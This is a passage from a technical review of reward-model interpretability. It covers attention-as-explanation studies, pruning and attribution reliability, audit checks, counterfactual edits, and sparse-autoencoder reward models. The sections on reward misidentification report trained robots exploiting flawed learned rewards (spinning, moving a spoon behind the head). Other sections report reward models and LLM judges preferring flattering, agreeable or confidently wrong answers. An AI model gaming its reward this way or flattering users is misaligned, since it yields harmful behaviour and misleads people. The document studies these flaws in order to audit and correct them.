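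Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention weight and by gradient size. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. They also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the network gave a large weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed that prediction by only 0.006.

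In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, which makes it easy to find some that barely change the model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word equal attention and trained the rest of the network. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news tasks from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks from different random starts to see how much attention varies from the starting point alone. For patients without diabetes, it varied so much that finding alternative weights with nearly the same predictions looked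 less remarkable.

In the first of the two remaining tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to give nearly the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights one text at a time, and the differences in attention were smaller. In the second, they used the attention weights from each network to guide a simpler model that looked at every word separately. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

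| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the alternatives, except on anaemia. This is evidence that attention isn't arbitrary, but like the feature-selection benchmarks, it shows which words are useful to a new model, not which ones the original network relied on. The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method failed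 to produce different attention.

Connection maps are open to a stronger version of Jain and Wallace's attack. Rescaling a network's hidden units can change how a map ranks the features without changing the network's output for any input. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would apply too, because ordinary training doesn't produce such extreme rescaling. The counterpart of their equal-attention test is a fixed random mask. On Cheetah-run, a fixed mask did almost as well as R2N's moving one, so the robot hardly needed the learned positions, and they may explain little.

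In other ways, connection maps are better evidence than attention weights. Attention acts on internal states that already mix the words together, and Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing caused the poor correlations. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that kept the words separate, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. A first-layer weight likewise multiplies a single feature before any mixing. A zero in a connection map is also more informative than a zero attention weight, because a word that received no attention could still affect the output through its neighbours' states.

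In the simple attention models, only one output layer followed attention. A reward model has several layers after its first, and these can amplify, cancel or discard what the first layer passes on. The better correlations for simple attention models are therefore weak evidence that input strength shows what a deep network depends on.

### Explanations after pruning

Two studies from 2026 tested whether attributions stay reliable when developers remove parts of a model. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions by up to 95%. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the gradients at a late layer. They measured stability by comparing the top 20% of pixels before and after pruning, and faithfulness with deletion curves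 without retraining.

The results depended on the pruning method. With magnitude pruning, the heat maps hardly changed at low sparsity, but both measures fell sharply at high sparsity. With random pruning, they fell sharply almost immediately. Of the two gradient-based methods, SNIP preserved both measures better. With GraSP, the heat maps soon differed from the original's but stayed fairly faithful to the pruned model. A changed explanation therefore isn't necessarily wrong, because the pruned model may use different parts of the image.

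Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison of pruning methods is unfair. They trained the networks further after SNIP and GraSP had chosen their masks, but not after magnitude or random pruning. The extra training could account for much of the difference.

Their measurements inside the networks are still useful. After magnitude pruning to 95%, at least 99% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero, so small changes in the activity of units at that layer had almost no effect on the prediction, even though most of the units were still active. Similarly, a first-layer connection that survives pruning can be misleading if the rest of the network no longer passes its signal on.

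Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and tested them on eight datasets. They ranked the words in each prompt with SHAP and LIME; LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered versions of the prompt. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average fall when only those words are kept, so lower is better. The table gives the LIME results for Llama-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

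| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer left accuracy almost unchanged but made the explanations much less faithful by both measures. Removing four layers restored most of that faithfulness. This case is extreme, but faithfulness often changed erratically while accuracy stayed steady. An auditor therefore can't infer from a pruned model's accuracy that its explanations are still reliable.

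Meanwhile, the top-ranked words matched the words people had marked as relevant about as well as before. That comparison used only a few examples per dataset, but it suggests that an auditor might not notice the loss of faithfulness by looking at the explanations. Both measures also depend on the model's confidence, so a general loss of confidence can look like a loss of faithfulness. Removing whole layers is also quite different from removing single weights, so these effects may differ in size in sparse reward models.

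### Checks for a connection map

Each of these tests suggests a check that a developer or auditor could run on a reward model with named input features. The checks all assume that every feature has the same variance, so that units of measurement don't distort the weights.

1. Randomise the preferences. Train several reward models on the real preferences and several more on the same pairs with each preference decided by a coin toss. Compare the maps by rank correlation. If a real map resembles the coin-toss maps as closely as it resembles the other real ones, its ranking reflects the inputs and the training method, and not what people preferred.
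2. Randomise the later layers. The map won't change, so measure each feature's effect on the score before and after. With random later layers, the effects should roughly follow the sizes of the first-layer weights. If they follow them much less closely in the trained model, its later layers have changed which features matter, and the map has missed it.
3. Ablate features in the trained model, which no one appears to have done for R2N. Give each feature its value from another real behaviour and measure the change in the score difference between the two behaviours in a pair. Compare the results with input strength, path magnitude and a random ranking. Then ablate random groups of low-ranked features together, because duplicates can hide one another's effects.
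4. Remove a feature and retrain. Hooker and colleagues advise masking any inputs that the original model is known to ignore, so disconnected features should stay disconnected. If a developer removes the word count and the new model's scores still rise with length, other features are acting as proxies for it. The auditor then has to test whether the original model uses those proxies too.
5. Look for a different map with the same scores. Train a second model to match the first one's scores while penalising any similarity between their maps. If it can disconnect a feature entirely, the training data don't settle whether that feature matters. The auditor needs new pairs in which it varies independently of the others.

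The ablation check matters most because only it directly measures what the deployed model depends on. The auditor should repeat it after any further pruning or training, and run it on behaviour from a system trained to raise the score.

The auditor should report an error rate instead of a pass or a fail, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice. Suppose the auditor takes the 20 features whose ablation changes the score differences most and finds that 3 of them are missing from the map's top 20. The map then misses 15% of those features. That rate might be low enough for deciding what to test next, but it would be far too high for ruling features out. The rate may also differ between kinds of input, so a map that is accurate for maths questions would need a separate check for medical advice.

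## What reward models are known to rely on, and whether sparsity would reveal it

Researchers have found serious flaws in learned rewards without using sparse weights, mostly by changing an input and recording how the score changed. These flaws make good test cases for connection maps because the feature responsible is already known. None of the networks had a sparse first layer, so we have to infer what a map would have shown from how each network used its inputs.

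### Rewards that follow the wrong cue

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward in simple games. This should be easier than learning from people's comparisons, yet some of the networks learned strange rules.

In one game, an agent moves on an 11 × 11 grid and earns 1 point for reaching a goal square at either the top left or the bottom right. The network receives an image from before each move and another from after it. To apply the real rule, it would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But Michaud and colleagues computed the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel and found that the network was sensitive mainly to the second image. They guessed that it gives a reward whenever no goal is visible in that image. That rule works on the training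 data because the goal disappears only when the agent is standing on it.

They tested the guess with handmade images. With the goal removed, the network gave a reward of about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, it gave about 0. With many goals, the reward was negative. Agents trained on this reward did well in the original game and even in a version with two goals. But in a game with an object that destroys all the goals, the reward would encourage an agent to go straight to that object.

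In the Atari game Seaquest, the network depended mainly on the score display. The display changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network could predict the reward without learning anything about the game. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predictions became very noisy. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the network used the position of the ball instead.

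The Seaquest flaw did less harm than one might expect. Agents trained on the learned reward scored 712 with the display and 540 without it, while agents trained on the true reward fell from 1,746 to 934. Michaud and colleagues note that a large change in a reward may not affect what an agent learns. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent learns, but swapping the rewards of the two best states can change it a lot. An ablation test can therefore detect a real dependence that does no harm.

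### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward networks trained on comparisons of robot behaviour. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, using the true reward to decide which behaviour was better. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

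| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the robot trained on the learned reward did badly, but it scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward. These robots had succeeded in raising the learned reward, so the fault was in the reward. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour in systems trained on it.

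The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network had learned a small positive effect of speed. The effect hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the arm could greatly increase its predicted reward by spinning very fast.

The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where moving it further back always helped. The network had learned to reward moving the spoon back without limit.

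The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The reward network had put too much weight on the commands to two joints, and it also rewarded a signed distance, as in Feeding. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and force, which the network failed to learn even though it received all the necessary inputs. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single input recording whether the robot had scratched.

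They also tried removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, which they call distractors. For Reacher, these are the joint angles, the arm's speeds and the target's coordinates, which make up 8 of the 13 inputs. Removing all 8 drastically improved the robot's behaviour, and the more they left in, the worse it got. Removing distractors didn't help with Feeding, because the flaw came from the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input the true reward depends on.

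### What a connection map would have shown

The table gives the likely result for each flaw if the network had been sparse and an auditor had looked at its connection map.

| Flaw | Input responsible | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid reward checks only for a visible goal | Second image | Partly shown: few connections from the first image |
| Seaquest reward follows the score display | Pixels of the display | Hidden: the filters are the same for the whole image |
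| Reacher reward encourages spinning | Speeds of the two joints | Flagged among other distractors, perhaps with a low rank |
| Feeding reward encourages moving behind the head | Position of the spoon | Hidden: this input should rank high |
| Itch Scratching reward encourages circling | Two joint commands, position of the tool | Partly shown: two of seven commands might stand out |

Reacher is the best case for sparse weights. If the columns for both speeds were empty, the network couldn't reward speed directly, and Tien and colleagues' removal experiment suggests that the robot would have behaved much better without the distractors. At R2N's 80% sparsity, a layer with 13 inputs and 128 hidden units has about 333 connections. The five inputs that matter could hold up to 640, so training could disconnect the distractors completely. But unlike planted noise, speed carries a little information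 about the preferences, so training may keep it connected.

The Feeding flaw would be invisible even in a perfect map. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth: negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. A good reward would be $-|d|$, but the network learned something closer to $d$, which is the same as long as the spoon stays in front. With $f$ for the ReLU,

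$$-|d| = -f(d) - f(-d), \qquad d = f(d) - f(-d).$$

Both rewards use two hidden units with input weights of 1 and −1. The input strength of $d$ is 2 in each, so the connection maps are identical. The rewards differ only in the sign of one weight in the next layer. With the spoon 0.2 past the mouth, the good reward is −0.2 and the bad one is +0.2. Path magnitude is also the same for both, because it ignores signs. Tien and colleagues found the flaw by plotting the gradient over time. It stayed positive behind the head, where it should have turned negative.

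Some flaws come from a missing input. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the Feeding network's inputs, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included the food. A map of the network can't show an input that the network doesn't receive, though an auditor could notice the gap from the list of inputs alone.

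The same study also tested HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs. The learned reward was badly wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly right with 7,140. Cheetah-run, the task with the most detailed evidence on R2N, has a similarly simple reward, so it may be a poor test of whether sparse maps reveal serious flaws.

### Length, style and agreement in text

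Length and flattery aren't inputs to a text reward model, so researchers measure reliance on them by rewriting answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how four reward models and three general language models used as judges respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out some of the accidental changes from rewriting. Three people also judged each pair.

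The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed in more than half. Strong reliance on a feature isn't always a fault, though. With lists, the models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too.

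On average across the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. The training data may explain part of the difference. When only one of two training answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and for lists the figure was 65.5%. A model seems able to learn a preference from even a slight imbalance in the data.

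Agreement with the user had less effect on the reward models, whose preferences were close to people's. The language models used as judges preferred the flattering answer in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of the five reward models they tested fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Every model also scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. A chatbot trained on such a reward would learn not to express uncertainty.

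Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias from the trained models. They averaged the model's final internal state over answers with the feature and over answers without it, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and subtracted that direction from the state before scoring. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It didn't work well for agreement with the user or sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models.

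These results suggest that such biases may be hard to find in individual weights. A direction usually combines many units, so even the easier biases may not belong to any one unit or connection, and the harder ones didn't reduce to a single direction. The biases also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that exploits of length and of agreement occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal states. Training a system to exploit one also increased the other. A feature found there and labeled "length" might therefore also respond to agreement.

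### Editing the answer and measuring the score

Counterfactual testing changes one property of an answer, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and measures the change in score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, built such a test into the training of reward models. For each training pair, they edit the preferred answer in ways that shouldn't affect its quality:

- Formatting: remove headings, bullet points and bold text.
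- Length: cut redundant text if the preferred answer is much longer than the other one.
- Tone: replace flattering, overconfident or formulaic phrases.
- Verbosity: remove repetition and filler.

Simple rules make the edits, and automatic checks reject any that change the answer too much. An edited answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 85% for maths and 75% for code. Edits to maths and code must also keep every number.

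The score margin $m$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. If edit $k$ changes the margin to $m_k$, the test records

$$\Delta_k = |m - m_k|$$

and whether $m_k$ is negative, which means that the preference has flipped. The pair's sensitivity $s$ is the average of $\Delta_k$ plus a penalty for flips. In training, the pair then gets the weight

$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s).$$

Suppose the original margin is 0.5, and two edits change it to 0.4 and −0.1. The changes are 0.1 and 0.6, averaging 0.35, and the second edit flips the preference. If the penalty for flips is 0.2 times the share of edits that cause one, it adds 0.1. The sensitivity is then 0.45, and the pair counts for 0.55 of a normal pair.

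Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench Hard, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Random guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model only went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. The extra scoring increased the computation needed for training by about 12%.

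When Liu and colleagues measured the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5%, worse than with ordinary training. Updating them throughout training gave the best result, because a model relies on style for different pairs as it learns.

An audit could use the edits without the reweighting. The auditor should then keep the sign of each change instead of taking the absolute value, because some reward models penalise length. When comparing models, the auditor should also divide each change by the model's typical margin or count only the flips, because one model's scores may be spread ten times as widely as another's.

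The main weakness is the quality of the edits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may remove useful information or leave some of the shortcut in place, and that they edited only preferred answers. An edited answer that shares 55% of its tokens with the original can easily have lost something important. Removing a feature also seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated plain rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 for adding a feature but 7.97 for removing it. The paper's own method, which guides the rewrite with evidence, scored 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. If a rewrite leaves part of a feature in place, the reward model will tend to look less dependent on that feature than it is.

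Natural pairs avoid this problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times its length and had at least as much formatting. But two natural answers differ in many ways, so a mistake can't be attributed to length alone.

Both kinds of test cover only features that someone has thought of. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, corrects for a fixed list that includes the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A reward model may rely on a shortcut that isn't on any list, so auditors would still like a way to read the features from the model.

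### Sparse features in place of sparse weights

One approach is to leave the language model's weights dense and build the score from the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that earlier methods of making a reward function readable from the start, such as decision trees, can hurt its performance. Recent results with autoencoders are much better in this respect.

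*SparseRM* starts with an existing autoencoder and a frozen language model. It records which features are active at the last token of each preferred answer and each rejected one. It then selects the 128 features most over-represented among the preferred answers and the 128 most over-represented among the rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal state, and the method measures how far the state extends along each of the 256 directions. A small network turns these 256 numbers into a score. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of three alternatives.

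| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of autoencoder features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions are almost as accurate as the full state, and training them needs only about 130,000 weights. Language models aligned using this reward model also scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those aligned using the dense version. But random directions come within three points, much as random masks sometimes do in sparse networks, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the reason for the score.

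The score is also hard to trace to individual features. An autoencoder feature is inactive on most texts, but the state nearly always has at least a small component along the feature's direction, because the directions overlap. A direction labelled "refusal" can therefore affect the score of an answer in which the refusal feature is inactive. The small network then mixes all 256 numbers in a hidden layer of 512 units, so no single weight gives the effect of a feature. The published comparisons replace whole sets of directions and don't measure the effect of any single direction.

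SARM, the model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, is easier to read. Its developers train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, using the last token of each sentence. They discard all the later layers and compute the score directly from the features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In the largest version, about 190 of some 65,000 features are active on any one answer, so each score is an exact sum of about 190 terms. This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a well-known conventional model with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4.

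SARM's developers also tested the effect of multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while those for other answers hardly changed. The second result follows partly from the design, since changing a weight can't affect an answer on which the feature is inactive. The experiment shows that the feature is active mainly on the intended answers, but not what in the text activates it.

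The labels are the main difficulty, because a language model writes them after looking at examples. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "Ethical considerations", but its published examples include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, labelled "Guidance and support", also has friendly closing remarks among its examples. An auditor who relied on the labels would approve of both features, but reading the examples might lead them to suspect that the reward model favours stock phrases. They could test this by deleting the closing sentence from real answers.

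The layers below the features also remain opaque. Reward training changes these layers while the autoencoder stays fixed, so they can learn to activate an existing feature in response to something new. If longer answers came to activate "Guidance and support" more strongly, the model would reward length without having a length feature. SARM's developers acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match concepts people care about.

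### A sparse final layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, apply sparsity to the weights again, but only at the last step. They keep a trained network, scale its final internal features to the same mean and variance, and fit a new linear output layer with the elastic net. This method combines the lasso's penalty with one on squared weights:

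$$\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_i|\beta_i| + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i\beta_i^2\Big),$$

where the $\beta_i$ are the output weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ the balance between its parts. For an image classifier, 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

Weight sizes mean much more in the output layer than in a first layer, because no later layer can amplify or reverse the signal and the scaling removes differences in units. Wong and colleagues tested whether the largest weights identify the features the network needs. They restricted each output layer to its top features, 10 per class for images and 5 for text, and then to all the others. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

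| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Film reviews | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

On film reviews, the dense layer does little better than chance using only its five largest weights, and removing them barely affects its performance. In the sparse layer, the top five account for all of the performance. This is the clearest published evidence that sparsity can turn weights into a useful ranking, although it ranks internal features rather than inputs.

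People could also use the sparse layer to predict the image classifier's behaviour. Wong and colleagues showed participants pictures of five features and asked which of three images the model would rate highest for an unnamed class. Participants were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

The most useful case for an audit is a toxic-comment classifier that developers had retrained to stop it treating mentions of identity groups as toxic. In the sparse layer, identity words were now prominent among the features that counted against toxicity, which suggested that the bias had reversed. Wong and colleagues checked this by appending the word "christianity" to toxic sentences. The prediction changed to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the dense layer. The sparse layer had therefore led them to a flaw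 in the dense model that they hadn't been able to see from the dense layer's own weights.

The method should transfer easily to reward models, which usually already have a linear output layer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a preference depends on the output weights multiplied by the difference between two answers' internal features. A sparse output layer can therefore be fitted by logistic regression on those differences with a sparsity penalty. The features would still need labels, and the layers that compute the features would be as hard to interpret as before.

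### Guarantees, rankings and measured effects

The table compares what each method gives an auditor.

| Method | Result | Inputs covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty first-layer column | Guarantee that an input has no effect of its own | All | Sparse training; 100 to 1,000 times the computation for text models |
| Connection map | Ranking of inputs, with unknown accuracy | None in particular | The same |
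| Gradients and hand-made inputs | Ranking with directions, then measured effects | Those tried | Little computation, much human effort |
| Counterfactual edits | Measured effect of a named feature | Edited answers | Writing and checking the edits |
| SparseRM | Score from 256 directions, without a simple breakdown | Any answer scored | An existing autoencoder and a small network |
| SARM | Exact breakdown of each score, with uncertain labels | Any answer scored | About 80 GPU-hours and a new reward model |
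| Sparse final layer | Short ranking of internal features | Data used to fit the layer | Hours on one GPU |

Only the empty column guarantees anything about an input. A zero weight in SARM's output layer or in a sparse final layer guarantees that one internal feature adds nothing to the score, but other features may act as proxies for it.

The methods work best together. In the toxic comments example, researchers used a sparse layer to identify a possible flaw and edited sentences to measure it. If an auditor takes 1,000 pairs of answers and writes four edited versions of one answer in each pair, the model has to score 6,000 answers in all, which takes little compute compared with training it. Most of the effort goes into checking that the edits preserve the answer's meaning.

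The inputs used to audit a reward model may matter more than the audit method. Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. A larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the preference data used for training (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour of robots trained on the learned rewards (0.71 against 0.60). Auditing only on the preference data would have led to choosing the wrong network, so edits and ablations should also be tested on behaviour from a system trained on the reward.
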